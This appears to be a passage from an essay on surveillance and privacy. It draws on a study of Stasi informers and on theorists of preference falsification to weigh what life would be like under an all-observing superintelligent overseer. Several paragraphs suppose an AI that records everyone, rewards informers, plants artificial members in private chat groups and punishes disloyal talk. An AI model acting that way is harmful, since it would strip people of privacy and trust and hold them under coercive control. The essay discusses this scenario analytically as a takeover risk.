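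To get around this, Lichter and colleagues compared places on either side of administrative borders, which were likely to be similar in other ways. They also used features of the Stasi's administration to isolate differences in spying that did not simply reflect what local people were like. They found that more spying lowered trust in other people and in institutions, and that this effect outlasted the Stasi. They also found lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment where there had been more spies.

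The method works only if nothing else that affects trust changed at the same borders. It also compares more spying with less, so it cannot show what would happen if surveillance were complete. The collapse of East Germany in 1989 shows that a state with a great many informers can still fail to prevent an uprising.

The results also concern a particular kind of surveillance, in which a colleague or friend could be reporting to the police. Anyone who knows this has a reason to distrust everyone. A superintelligence that listened through microphones would not need informers, so neighbours who knew it could hear them might still trust one another. If it kept what it heard to itself, they would also have some privacy from their bosses and relatives. But it could destroy their trust by rewarding informers, or by filling private chat groups with artificial members, as Ball imagined the FBI doing.

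### What unobserved life is worth

Losing every private place would harm even people who never meant to resist. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and would rather be honest. Nate Shaw had to pretend around his landlord, but under an overseer that punished disloyal talk, people would have to pretend at dinner and in bed as well.

Habit could make this easier to bear, and Chen and Zhan thought people had got used to the surveillance they studied. People can relax under cameras that seldom lead to punishment, but they might not get used to an overseer that punished every careless remark. If the overseer ignored what they said and kept them fed and healthy, many might stop thinking about it.

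Privacy also protects people who mistreat others. Scott acknowledged in his interview with Vacarme that dominated groups have power relations of their own, which silence some of their members. Lukes mentions an Indian woman, described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who had no sense that her violent husband was wronging her. An overseer that saw the violence and stopped it might make her safer and freer than she was in an unobserved home. That is a good argument for letting someone see into violent households, but a much weaker one for recording everyone all the time.

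It would be hard to find out how well people were living under total observation. Suppose 95 per cent of them said they were content. Some might be afraid to say anything else, some might have lowered their expectations, as Sen thought the Bengali widows had, and some might really be content. Lukes accepts that it is often wise to adjust our hopes to what is possible. Elster distinguishes people who deliberately change their desires, as Stoics and Buddhists try to, from people whose desires shrink without their noticing. All these people could give the same answer to a survey, so a high score would be weak evidence that total observation was harmless.

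Even so, life under a gentle overseer would very probably be better than extinction. People could raise children, make music and eat with their friends while a machine recorded them, and most of the value of these things does not depend on secrecy. Slaves kept up families and a religion under far crueller rule, but secret meetings helped them, so their endurance does not show how well people would cope without such meetings.

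The crueller the overseer, the less clear it is that life under observation is better than extinction. Life in a permanent, worldwide thought-reform camp might be worse than no life at all. Isolation and punishment would cause most of the harm there, and observation would make both harder to escape. Even a life that is better than extinction could be much worse than the same life with some privacy.
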